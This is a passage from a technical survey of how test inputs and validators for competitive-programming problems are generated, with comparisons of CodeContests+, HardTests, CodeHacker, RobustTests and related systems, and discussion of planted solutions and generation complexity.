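Testlib's random seed depends on the command, so adding a label that the generator ignores, such as a `2` at the end of the fourth line, gives another path with different letters and queries. The agent may not set the seed itself. Wang and colleagues released five versions of the dataset, which run each command one to five times and average 25 to 98 tests per problem.

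A second agent reads the same statement, lists the conditions again and writes a validator, which the system runs on every generated file. If a file violates a condition, the validator reports which condition and, where possible, which line. The first agent uses the report to revise the generator and the commands, and the cycle repeats until every file passes. A known correct solution then computes the expected outputs.

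The experiments with printed graphs give some idea of how much such feedback can help. Wei and colleagues also had models revise their graphs after an automatic check. Telling the model only whether its graph passed accounted for 75% of the improvement, and the results levelled off after about five rounds.

### A valid but repetitive generator

Wang and colleagues print one generator in full, for Codeforces problem 152E. The input gives a grid, the number of flowers on each square, and the positions of k important squares. The program must choose a connected set of squares that contains all the important ones and as few flowers as possible. The generator takes the grid's size, k, and a type that determines where the important squares lie.

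The types include "line" and "block", but the code for both runs the same loop and picks the first k squares in reading order, which are always connected. Eight of the 20 commands use one of these two types. Two other commands have only one important square, and another puts two important squares next to each other on a grid of four squares. In these eleven tests, a program that chooses only the important squares, without trying to connect them, finds the best answer.

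New seeds don't help, because they mainly change the numbers of flowers. The other nine commands should still catch the faulty program, but more than half of the tests are much weaker than their names suggest. All of them are valid, so the validator reports no errors to the agent.

### Scores on 1.72 million submissions

Wang and colleagues also ran their validators on the 1.18 million generated tests in the original CodeContests, and 67.1% passed. All the tests in CodeContests+ pass, but only because the system discards any that fail.

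A better comparison uses submissions with known verdicts. The team sampled up to 100 correct and 100 wrong submissions per problem, and included only problems with at least ten of each. Testing the resulting 1.72 million submissions required more than 300 million program runs. With 98 tests per problem, CodeContests+ exceeded a given threshold for both true positive rate and true negative rate on almost twice as many problems as CodeContests did.

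The version with only 25 tests per problem already had over 80% more such problems than CodeContests, which has 101 tests per problem. So the gain came mostly from replacing the tests and changing how outputs were judged, and only a little from running more tests.

Invalid inputs may have caused the old dataset's poor results, and so may comparing each program's output with a single stored output. About a quarter of the problems on Codeforces accept several correct outputs. For example, if the task is to order the vertices of an acyclic graph so that every edge points forward, there may be a huge number of correct orders, and a valid test that stores only one of them can reject most correct programs. For CodeContests+, a third agent therefore chooses or writes a checker for every problem, a program that decides whether an output is correct. In the dataset of He et al., 25.4% of the problems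 similarly require a special comparison.

The two teams' measurements of the old tests are hard to reconcile. In Wang and colleagues' sample, the average true positive rate can't be higher than 65%, because almost every correct submission failed on more than 4,000 of the problems. He and colleagues measured a rate of 86% for human submissions to 800 Codeforces problems. The difference could come from the choice of problems or from a more lenient comparison of outputs in the second study. If the comparison explains it, missing checkers caused many of the wrong rejections in CodeContests.

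The 67.1% is also uncertain, because language models wrote the validators. A validator that is too strict makes the old dataset look worse than it is by rejecting valid tests, and one that overlooks a condition makes it look better. Wang and colleagues give no error rate for their validators. They also don't report an experiment that measures the effect of validity alone, such as judging all the old tests with the new checkers, then removing only the invalid inputs to see how the two rates change.

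Even the verdicts on the submissions can be wrong. One submission to Codeforces problem 392D passed all the official tests but prints 2 on a generated input whose correct answer is 3. The submission is labeled correct in the data, so rejecting it lowers the generated tests' true positive rate.

### Small gains in training

Wang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model separately on each dataset. A program earned a reward of +1 if it passed all tests and −1 otherwise. They evaluated the trained models on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, and averaged over 15 attempts per problem.

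| Problems | Trained with CodeContests | Trained with CodeContests+ |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.958 | 0.965 |
| Medium | 0.786 | 0.812 |
| Hard | 0.329 | 0.340 |

All three differences favour CodeContests+, but they are small, and the averages over 15 attempts don't show how much the results would vary if the team repeated the training. Chambon and colleagues estimated this variation for their own models on 302 problems. After full training, two runs had to differ by about 1.6 to 2 percentage points before the difference was unlikely to be chance. By that rough threshold, only the 2.6-point gain on medium problems is unlikely to be chance. The threshold may be too low here, because each row of the table covers only part of the benchmark.

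It is also unclear what the two training runs compared. Wang and colleagues say in one passage that they used the same problems for both datasets, but in another they describe comparing the original CodeContests with a filtered subset of CodeContests+, which contains only problems on which both rates are at least 0.9. If the second description is right, the runs differed in their problems as well as their tests. If both runs used the problems in the filtered subset, the selection still favoured CodeContests+, because the team had chosen those problems for how well the new tests worked. In either case, the comparison can't show that valid inputs alone caused the gain.

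In a cleaner comparison, He and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on about 5,000 problems, once with the tests from TACO and once with their own, and kept everything else the same. On 105 LiveCodeBench problems, the untrained model solved 38.5% at the first attempt. This fell to 37.0% after training with TACO's tests and rose to 39.4% with the new ones. With ten attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 56.2%, the model trained with TACO's tests 57.1%, and the model trained with the new tests 64.8%, a difference of eight problems between the two trained models. The new tests seem to have helped, although they differ from TACO's in size and variety as well as validity.

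Large inputs matter most when training is meant to produce fast programs. Chambon and colleagues measured how often a model's program was both correct and ranked in the faster half of human solutions. With ordinary training, their 32-billion-parameter model did this 30.7% of the time. Adding large generated inputs to the tests raised the figure to about 35.6%, a gain they consider borderline given the size of their test set. The figure reached 50.4% only when they also rewarded programs for ranking well against human solutions.

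### When the validator is wrong

Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of validator error. The agent may understand a condition but code it incorrectly, or it may overlook the condition. To catch coding mistakes, they run the validator on the sample inputs from the problem statement, which are certainly valid. If the validator rejects one, the agent receives the sample and the validator's output and tries again. They have no automatic method for finding conditions the agent overlooked.

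The samples can reveal only that a validator is too strict, and only if the mistake affects small inputs. Suppose the validator for the tree problem limits n to 10,000 instead of 100,000. The five-vertex sample still passes, and so does every other small file. The sample also passes if a mistake in the tree check lets cycles through, because the sample has no cycle.

The example validator in their paper has errors of both kinds. It checks inputs for a problem about colouring a map, in which each country is a polygon and no two countries may overlap. An input may contain at most 35 maps, but the validator never counts them, so a file with several hundred maps would pass, and a correct program could exceed the time limit on it.

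The agent's validator checks for overlapping countries by looking for a corner of one polygon strictly inside the other and for edges that cross. If two countries are the same square, all their corners lie on each other's borders and no edges cross, so the validator accepts them although they overlap completely. No sample input would reveal this mistake.

An oversight in the validator does no harm if the generator respects the condition anyway. The dangerous case is when both programs miss the same condition. Suppose each agent overlooks some condition in 10% of problems. If these oversights were independent, both would occur together in 1% of problems. But both agents read the same statement, and a condition that appears only once in the middle of a story is easy for either to miss. If such wording misleads both agents in 5% of problems, and their other oversights are independent, the combined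 rate is just over 5%. (These percentages are only an illustration.)

The feedback can also remove valid tests. If the validator wrongly requires at least two vertices, it rejects the file with n = 1, and the first agent may delete the command that generated it. The remaining tests are all valid and correct programs still pass, but so does a program that crashes on a single vertex.

In He and colleagues' system, the generator and validator are even more closely linked. GPT-4o writes the validator first, and the prompt for the generators includes it along with a correct solution. The team found that including them makes valid inputs more likely. But if the validator lacks the tree condition, the model may well write generators that let the edges form any graph, even though the prompt includes a warning that the validator may not check everything.

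The prompt does tell the model to check whatever follows the words "It's guaranteed that", where conditions are easy to miss. In Codeforces problem 1096A, for example, the program receives two numbers l and r and must find two different numbers in the range from l to r, one of which divides the other. The statement guarantees that such a pair exists. The input `3 5` satisfies the limits on l and r but has no solution, because doubling even the smallest number, 3, gives 6, which is out of range. GPT-4o turned the guarantee into the condition that 2l is at most r. Its validator checks this condition, and its generator draws r from 2l upwards.

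The prompt allows the validator to skip any condition that would take too long to check or make the code too complicated. One example in the prompt is an array computed from a hidden permutation. The validator checks only the array's length and the range of n, while the generator draws a permutation and computes the array from it, so the result is valid by construction. The prompt also forbids loops that keep drawing until a condition holds (rejection sampling). It lets the generator ignore conditions it can't enforce in reasonable time, so some conditions may be missing from both programs by design.

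### Using agreement between solutions as a filter

Inputs that pass the validator still need expected outputs. He et al. run up to eight human-written solutions on all the inputs for a problem. If two solutions give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs, those outputs become the expected ones. The pipeline produced tests for 26,600 of 32,500 problems, or 81.9%. For 6.6% of the problems, all the supposedly correct solutions were wrong. The agreement filter removed every output for another 5.9%, and 3.7% had no valid inputs. The pipeline used GPT-4o, so with a current model fewer problems would probably end up without valid inputs, but the incorrect human solutions would remain.

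Chambon and colleagues filter much more strictly. A language model writes ten generators for each problem, and the system draws 15 candidate tests from each. It keeps a test only if the human solutions agree on the output, then drops tests on which too many solutions crash or time out. It also removes solutions that the tests contradict, as well as problems that have few correct solutions or many wrong solutions that still pass. Only 22% of the problems remain.

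| Project | Main check on the inputs | Source of the expected outputs | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | validator by a separate agent, tested on the samples | a known correct solution, with a checker for each problem | 11,690 of 13,610 problems, after removal of unsuitable ones |
| He and colleagues | validator by GPT-4o, which may skip costly conditions | two human solutions that agree on over 90% of inputs | 26,600 of 32,500 problems |
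| Chambon and colleagues | agreement between human solutions, few crashes and timeouts | human solutions | 2,723 of 12,275 problems |

The percentage of problems that each project keeps doesn't measure how good its generators are, because the projects remove problems for different reasons. Chambon and colleagues, for example, discarded many problems to get more reliable verdicts.

Agreement between solutions is a useful filter, but it can keep invalid inputs and discard valid, useful ones. It would keep the graph with the ring, for example, if the solutions happened to agree on it, as they might. If many of the accepted solutions to the tree problem are recursive and crash on a path with 100,000 vertices, a limit on crashes removes the path and keeps the shallow trees. Similarly, if CodeContests+ had required every accepted submission to agree, it would have lost the test that exposed the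 faulty submission to problem 392D.

### Testing without a human solution

*Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that solves contest problems. It has to test its own programs before submitting them, and during a contest it has no human solutions to compare them with. One of its agents, the Oracle, writes a testlib generator, a validator, a reference solution and, if necessary, a checker. The reference solution must first reproduce all the sample outputs. The Oracle then generates further inputs and tries to confirm each expected output with a separate check, using a custom checker or another correct solution where one is available. If it confirms too few, it discards the whole set and tries again with a different kind of reference solution.

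Another agent, the Hacker, looks for inputs that break a particular program, as CodeHacker does. It builds corner cases, inputs of maximum size or strings with equal hash values. During training, it earns a reward for inputs that pass the validator and for inputs that break the program.

Li and colleagues tested both agents on programs with known verdicts. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the language model, the results were as follows:

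| Tests from | Wrong programs rejected | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 82.4% | 96.8% |
| Hacker | 87.6% | 92.9% |
| Both | 92.8% | 96.0% |

Two other models gave the same pattern with slightly lower figures. The Hacker's tests catch more wrong programs, but they also reject 7.1% of the correct ones, more than twice as many as the Oracle's tests do.

The combined system in the last row must discard or overrule some of the Hacker's tests. If it applied all the tests of both agents, a program would have to pass the Hacker's tests as well as the Oracle's, so at most 92.9% of the correct programs could pass, but 96.0% did. Most of the tests the system removes appear to have rejected correct programs.

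## What hard-to-encode conditions leave untested

A generator that always prints the smaller vertex of an edge first never tests the edge `2 1`, but a few lines of relabelling fix this. Other conditions take far more work to encode, which suggests a general argument about tests:

1. A generator produces only the inputs in its support, and the support depends on how the author encoded the invariants.
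2. Some invariants are costly to encode in full, so authors encode a narrower condition that guarantees them.
3. Some mistakes show only on valid inputs that the narrower condition leaves out.
4. Programs with these mistakes pass the tests, so passing overstates how correct a program is.

The statement about support is true by definition, and the conclusion follows from the rest. We still need evidence of how often authors narrow a condition because it is hard to encode, and how often the inputs they leave out would have exposed a mistake. Authors can also drop a problem whose condition is hard to encode, or omit the condition and get invalid inputs.

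### From ranges to Hamiltonian cycles

| Invariant | An encoding that works | What the tests lose |
|---|---|---|
| Range, such as n from 1 to 100,000 | draw n from the range | no inputs, but n is 10 or less only once in 10,000 draws |
| Count, such as n letters | draw n first, then repeat n times | no inputs |
| Distinct numbers | shuffle, or redraw repeats | no inputs, but long runs of consecutive numbers are very rare |
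| Connected graph | random tree plus random edges, relabelled | no inputs, but long distances are very rare |
| Simple polygon | sort random points by their angle around a centre | every polygon that is not fully visible from some point inside it |
| Guaranteed unique answer | a special structure with a proof of uniqueness, or a solver that looks for a second answer | inputs without that structure, or inputs too hard for the solver |
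| Guaranteed Hamiltonian cycle | hide a cycle, then add edges | no inputs, but the cycle may be easy to find |

A Hamiltonian cycle is a Hamiltonian path that returns to its start. As with the path, generating a graph that contains one is much easier than checking whether a given graph does. In this table, only the encodings for polygons and unique answers make some valid inputs impossible to generate. The others can produce every valid input, and they weaken the tests only by making some inputs extremely rare.

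Generating inputs from a narrower condition can hide a mistake completely, as with simple polygons. A simple polygon is a closed outline of straight edges that don't cross or touch, except where neighbouring edges meet. If a generator picks random points and joins them in order of their angle around a central point, the outline never crosses itself. But every polygon it produces is star-shaped, meaning that a straight line from the centre reaches every other point without leaving the polygon. The letter U and a spiral are simple polygons without such a centre, so the generator never produces them, and a program that fails only on shapes like these passes every test.

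Suppose a problem asks for the smallest number of straight pieces in a path between two points inside the polygon. In a star-shaped polygon the answer is never more than two, because the path can go through the centre. A wrong program that prints 1 if the direct line stays inside and 2 otherwise would pass every test from this generator. It fails on a U-shaped polygon with long, thin arms, where a path between the tips of the arms needs three pieces.

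A more general generator joins the points in random order, then removes crossings one at a time. It replaces two crossing edges with two that don't cross by reversing the part of the outline between them. Each replacement shortens the outline, so the process eventually ends with a simple polygon (if no three points lie on a line). Every simple polygon is possible, since the random order may already produce it. But this method takes much more computation than sorting, because the first outline through 100,000 random points in a square has more than a billion crossings. A setter would probably use it for small polygons and build large spirals separately.

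### New parameters and new constructions

Better parameters improve such a generator only if its code can already construct the missing cases. A prompt in *CodeContests-O* (2026) gives a language model a problem statement and a generator, and tells it to write commands that make the generator produce as many special and adversarial cases as possible, using only arguments the generator accepts. For the tree problem, this helps if the generator has a parameter for the shape. For the sorted polygon, the model can increase the number of points or make their distances from the centre more extreme, but the result is always star-shaped. The prompt also mentions an "improved generator", so the model may also be able to change the code and add a new construction.

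Language models can write many such constructions. In *VeriContest* (2026), each generator comes with a proof, checked by the verification tool Verus, that every input it produces is valid. Many of the generators have several modes that produce structurally different inputs, and some modes produce inputs likely to cause failures, such as those with extreme sizes, degenerate structures or many duplicates. But the proof doesn't show that the generator can produce every valid input, so a generator limited to star-shaped polygons could pass the same kind of check.

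### Hiding a solution in the input

Many problem statements guarantee that an answer exists. A generator can meet this guarantee by witness planting, which means choosing the answer first and building the input around it. One contest problem gives a tree and, for each vertex, the sum of its distances to all other vertices. The program has to recover the edge lengths, and the statement guarantees that a solution in positive integers exists. Random sums almost never have such a solution, but a generator can choose the lengths, compute the sums and print the sums without the lengths. For a path of six vertices with all lengths equal to 1, the sums are 15, 11, 9, 9, 11 and 15.

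*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* uses this problem as its case study. A language model printed a test for the same path with the sums 15, 12, 9, 9, 12 and 15. Vertex 2 is closer than vertex 1 to the other four vertices by the length of the edge joining the pair, and the distance between the pair counts equally in both sums. The sum at vertex 2 must therefore be lower by four times that length. It is lower by 3, so the edge would have to have length 3/4, and the input is invalid. The validator checked the tree and the range of the sums but not the guarantee, and the paper presents this test as a successful example.

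A hidden solution can also make the input too easy. If a generator hides a Hamiltonian cycle on n vertices and adds n/4 random edges, about 61% of the vertices get no added edge. Both edges at such a vertex belong to the cycle, so a solver can immediately identify about 85% of the cycle's edges.

*Finding Planted Cycles in a Random Graph* (2025) describes a polynomial-time algorithm that recovers almost all of the hidden edges when the number of added edges is below a threshold. For a single cycle through every vertex, the threshold is the same n/4. *Phase Transitions in Planted k-Factor Recovery* (2025) proves that no method can recover almost the entire cycle with more added edges than that. This doesn't make the contest problem hard, because a program may print any Hamiltonian cycle, and a graph with many added edges is likely to have others. A setter should therefore vary the number of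 added edges.

Researchers have studied this bias most closely for logical formulas. A formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₅ or x₉", and a solution makes every clause true. To hide a solution, a generator draws random clauses and rejects those that the solution violates. A clause on three variables has eight versions, because each variable can be plain or negated, and the solution violates one of them. In the other seven, 12 of the 21 variable occurrences (57%) agree with the hidden solution. At 4.25 clauses per variable, roughly the ratio at which random formulas are hardest, a program that gives each variable the value most of its occurrences favour gets about 70% of the hidden values right.

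*Hiding Satisfying Assignments* reports that local search, which starts from a guess and changes one variable at a time, solves these formulas much more easily than solvable formulas that were not built around a solution. It proposes also hiding the opposite assignment, in which every value is reversed. The generator then also rejects the version of each clause in which all three occurrences agree with the original solution. In the six remaining versions, 9 of the 18 occurrences agree with that solution, so a majority vote no longer helps to find it.

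Jia, Moore and Strain report in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* that one local search program still solves these formulas in polynomial time. Their own generator hides one solution and chooses clauses with probability proportional to q^t, where t is the number of literals in the clause that agree with that solution. The bias toward the solution disappears when q + q² = 1, at q ≈ 0.618. With a smaller q, most literals disagree with the solution. Their theory and experiments suggest that both local and systematic search take exponential time on such formulas.

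Another option is to build hard instances from a different hard problem. *Hard Instance Generation for SAT* (Horie and Watanabe, 1998) translates factoring into formulas. A generator can multiply two large primes and encode the search for the factors as a formula. The solution is then known in advance, but a program that solves the formula has to factor the product.

All these methods keep the guarantee, but the tests they generate can differ enormously in difficulty. A submission that relies on a majority vote or a short local search might pass every test from the simplest generator. The guarantee is easy to encode in this case, but removing the traces of the hidden solution takes effort.

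### Calling a solver inside the generator

A generator can avoid these traces by drawing random inputs and using a solver to find which ones have a solution. Near the density where random formulas are hardest to solve, about half have a solution, so the generator needs only about two attempts on average. But each attempt needs a full search, which can take exponential time. If the generator stops working on a formula after a minute, it discards the inputs that are hardest for its solver.

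*The Complexity of Generating Test Instances* (Karg, Köbler and Schuler, 1999) considers search problems whose solutions are quick to check. It shows that, in theory, a generator with access to a solver for NP problems can produce solvable inputs, each with a solution, without making any solvable input much rarer than it should be. The paper also cites a result by Watanabe that makes it unlikely that every such problem has an efficient generator that works without a solver.

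To ensure that a test input has only one answer, the solver has to search for a second. A generator for number puzzles can start from a completed grid, remove one number at a time, and put a number back whenever the solver finds another way to fill the grid. This works for small puzzles. The problem about edge lengths doesn't need this extra search, because if suitable lengths exist, they are unique.

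In general, though, an efficient generator can't cover all inputs with a unique answer unless NP = co-NP, which most researchers consider false. *co-NP 集合の NP 集合による近似について* (Iwama, 1993) makes the underlying argument for formulas without any solution. If an efficient generator can produce an input, its random choices are a short proof that the input belongs to the set, because anyone can rerun the generator with the same choices. A generator for all unsolvable formulas would therefore give each of them a short proof of unsolvability, which would imply NP = co-NP.

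The argument also applies to unique answers. Given any formula F, we can add a new variable y and require that either y is true and F holds, or y and all the other variables are false. The all-false assignment always satisfies this condition, and it is the only solution exactly when F has none. So a complete generator for conditions with one solution would also provide short proofs that formulas are unsolvable.

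Iwama avoids this problem by generating only a subset of the unsolvable formulas. His generator starts from a plain contradiction and applies the steps of a proof backwards. Limiting how often it may duplicate a clause keeps it efficient but excludes some formulas. Raising the limit always adds more of them, but no polynomial limit covers them all if the conjecture holds. In this case, the author does have to encode a narrower condition.

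If input size is unlimited, no general method can take any condition a computer can check and either find a valid input or report that none exists. For example, take a program P and the condition "the input is a number k, and P finishes within k steps". A validator can check this by running P for k steps. But a method that could find a valid k or report that none exists would determine whether P ever finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every P. Contest inputs have size limits, so a generator could in principle try every possible file. The obstacle is then the time this takes, as in the result by Yu and colleagues on conditions that are easy to check but hard to generate for.

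### Simple specifications also leave mistakes untested

Most specifications contain no hard-to-encode conditions. Of the 271 problems that Sung and colleagues evaluated, 159 needed only variables. They had set aside another 23 for combinatorial conditions, about 8% of the total. Shi and colleagues needed human experts in under 5% of cases. Even with thirty tests from hand-written grammars, about 12% of the wrong submissions in Sung and colleagues' evaluation passed, which suggests that hard conditions are not the main reason wrong programs pass.

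Many mistakes depend on a particular wrong method, which no input specification describes. In Codeforces problem 1388A, the program receives a number N and must write it as a sum of four different positive integers, at least three of which are products of two different primes. One submission always prints 6, 10, 14 and N − 30. This is wrong only when N is 36, 40 or 44, because N − 30 then repeats one of the other numbers. A one-line generator that draws N uniformly from 1 to 200,000 can produce every valid input, but it hits one of these three values only about once in 67,000 draws.

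Another problem asks for the largest set of numbers from 1 to n whose factorials multiply to a perfect square. One submission uses the remainder of n divided by 4, along with a few further tests, to guess which numbers to leave out. CodeHacker, the system by Shi and colleagues, found that it fails for n = 998,787. In both problems, a better encoding of the specification would not have made a generator more likely to produce the input that exposed the error.

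### CodeHacker and its targets

CodeHacker designs test inputs to break a particular submitted program. It first tests its own validator and output checker. An agent then studies the submission, runs it on small inputs and uses Python to check suspicions, for example that a number grows too large for its variable. CodeHacker then attacks the program with three kinds of generators, including one that produces random and extreme inputs and one in which a language model writes a C++ program to target the suspected mistake and can revise it for up to five rounds.

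The third constructs hash collisions, which are different strings with the same hash value. For common hashes with fixed constants, CodeHacker uses an algorithm that finds short vectors in a lattice. For other hashes, it draws many random strings. If a hash has M possible values, about 1.18√M strings give an even chance that two of them collide. For four billion values, that is about 75,000 strings, whereas a single random pair has a one in four billion chance of colliding.

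CodeHacker targeted submissions that passed the tests in CodeContests+ although the original platform had rejected them. It broke 64.83% of them with the language model DeepSeek V3.2, and 23.76% when the same model answered without reasoning first. With GPT-5-Mini, it broke 51.40%. This fell to 46.60% without the revision rounds and to 50.12% without the random and extreme inputs. Only about 0.4% of the submissions triggered the collision generator, but it broke all of those.

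Shi and colleagues then added the successful inputs to CodeContests+ and compared the result with other datasets on 2,000 problems. They removed invalid tests before measuring the rates. In each cell with two figures, the first is for problems with one correct output and the second is for problems that need a special checker.

| Tests | Valid tests | Wrong submissions rejected | Correct submissions accepted |
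|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 71.41% | 76.33 / 77.69% | 98.96 / 84.73% |
| HardTests, by He and colleagues | 97.32% | 79.25 / 75.37% | 98.33 / 86.56% |
| TACO | 81.84% | 83.70 / 85.48% | 96.46 / 82.67% |
| CodeContests+ | 99.66% | 85.72 / 84.04% | 96.02 / 96.62% |
| CodeContests+ with CodeHacker's inputs | 100% | 96.31 / 96.05% | 95.86 / 96.38% |

Almost all the tests in CodeContests+ were already valid, yet they let about one in seven wrong submissions pass. The targeted inputs caught most of these. However, Shi and colleagues describe no separate pool of submissions for this comparison, so the 96% may include programs that CodeHacker had attacked individually. The gain could be smaller on new submissions with different mistakes.

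The old tests overstated correctness. When Shi and colleagues tested programs written by language models on the harder benchmark, the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell by 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points. DeepSeek V3.2 went from 83.3% to 81.6%. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-3.0-Flash, which had been almost level, swapped ranks.

They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each version of the dataset. Converted from percentages, the results are 122 of 287 LiveCodeBench problems solved before training, 126 after training on CodeContests+, and 134 after training with the added inputs. The eight-problem difference between the two trained models is weak evidence that the added inputs improve training.

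The validator errors they found show that authors do encode conditions too narrowly, but that a simple mistake can cause this even when the condition is easy to encode. For Codeforces problem 309C, the validator in CodeContests+ required certain exponents to be at least 1, although the statement allows 0, so it rejected every test with the smallest memory block. For problem 177C2, another validator allowed nearly two million friendships instead of 100,000, enough to make a correct program time out. Both conditions are plain numeric ranges, the easiest row of the table.

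### Tests built from faulty programs

RobustTests, the system in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, replaces real submissions with deliberately faulty programs. A language model writes them in nine calls per problem. The system keeps only programs that pass some but not all of the existing tests, and only one for each pattern of passes and failures. It gives the model batches of these programs, and the model prints inputs on which they should fail. A validator checks the inputs, a reference solution computes the outputs, and the system drops tests that all the faulty programs pass. Finally, it groups the new and old tests by which programs fail them and picks about 40 from different groups.

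For the problem about edge lengths, the system began with 177 tests and 12 faulty programs. The model added 75 tests. The validator rejected two, and another two made none of the faulty programs fail, which left 248 to choose from.

When selecting faulty programs, the system discards any that pass all the existing tests, because they might be correct. Every faulty program it keeps is therefore one that those tests already catch. New tests may still happen to expose other mistakes, but the system doesn't search for mistakes that the existing tests miss entirely. The model also prints the inputs itself, so an input as large as a tree with 100,000 vertices can come only from the existing tests.

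The RobustTests team trained a 32-billion-parameter model with different tests, about 40 per problem in each case, and measured its score on LiveCodeBench:

| Tests used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| HardTests method | 65.25 |
| CodeContests+ | 65.41 |
| Tests printed by a model from the statement | 65.75 |
| CodeContests-O | 66.21 |
| New tests, without selection for variety | 66.82 |
| Old tests, selected for variety | 66.91 |
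| New and old tests, selected for variety | 67.84 |
| The same, with partial credit for programs that pass some tests | 68.39 |

The full system leads CodeContests+ by 3.0 points. About 0.6 of these come from partial credit, 1.5 from choosing a more varied set of the old tests, and 0.9 from adding new tests. These individual gains could be chance, since Chambon and colleagues needed a difference of 1.6 to 2 points to rule out chance on a similar benchmark. The result supports using more varied tests, but the old tests already contained a good part of that variety. It doesn't show that the missing inputs were hard to encode.

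The validators rejected about 30% of the roughly 200 generated tests per problem, and a manual check found that about 10% of the accepted tests were still invalid. These errors probably cluster in problems where the validator doesn't check one of the guarantees, as with the edge lengths. If they were spread evenly, only about one in 70 sets of 40 tests would be entirely valid. In training with all-or-nothing rewards, removing the validator lowered the score from 67.84 to 66.02.

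### Fifty random tests against fifty chosen ones

Running more random tests takes less effort than studying mistakes. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. They gave a problem statement and one correct solution to five coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs. Each agent built up to 50 tests without seeing the official tests or the submissions to be checked.

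The official tests caught 93.6% of 26,682 wrong submissions to the contest platform AtCoder, excluding those whose only fault was being too slow. The agents' tests caught between 91.9% and 93.2%, and the same number of random inputs caught about 83%. On another collection, a single random input did about twice as well as a single input from an agent, but the random inputs soon began catching the same mistakes repeatedly. Late in the sequence, each additional input from the agent added about six times as much as each additional random one. More random tests therefore close part of the gap quickly and then almost stop helping.

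Xie and colleagues also ran the agents' tests on 20,375 submissions that AtCoder had accepted. One agent exposed mistakes in 589 of them, across 74 of 106 problems, and all five agents together exposed mistakes in 906, or 4.4%. A failure counted only if a validator accepted the input and several independent solutions agreed on the output. These results are good evidence that even official tests overstate correctness, but they provide little evidence about the cause, because the study doesn't sort the mistakes by the kind of condition involved.

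The agents' success also weakens the claim that hard-to-encode conditions must stay untested, since a model can now write special constructions in minutes. But models still get conditions wrong. Xie and colleagues confirmed that 906 accepted submissions were faulty, but discarded another 1,094 because every input that seemed to break them was illegal. Feedback appears to help. On 19 recent Codeforces problems, an agent's tests caught 90.3% of 62 faulty programs, while tests from a single call to the same model, with no feedback on whether its inputs were valid, caught 66.5%. However, the official AtCoder tests rejected 1,136 wrong submissions that had passed the tests from the agent with the 589 finds.
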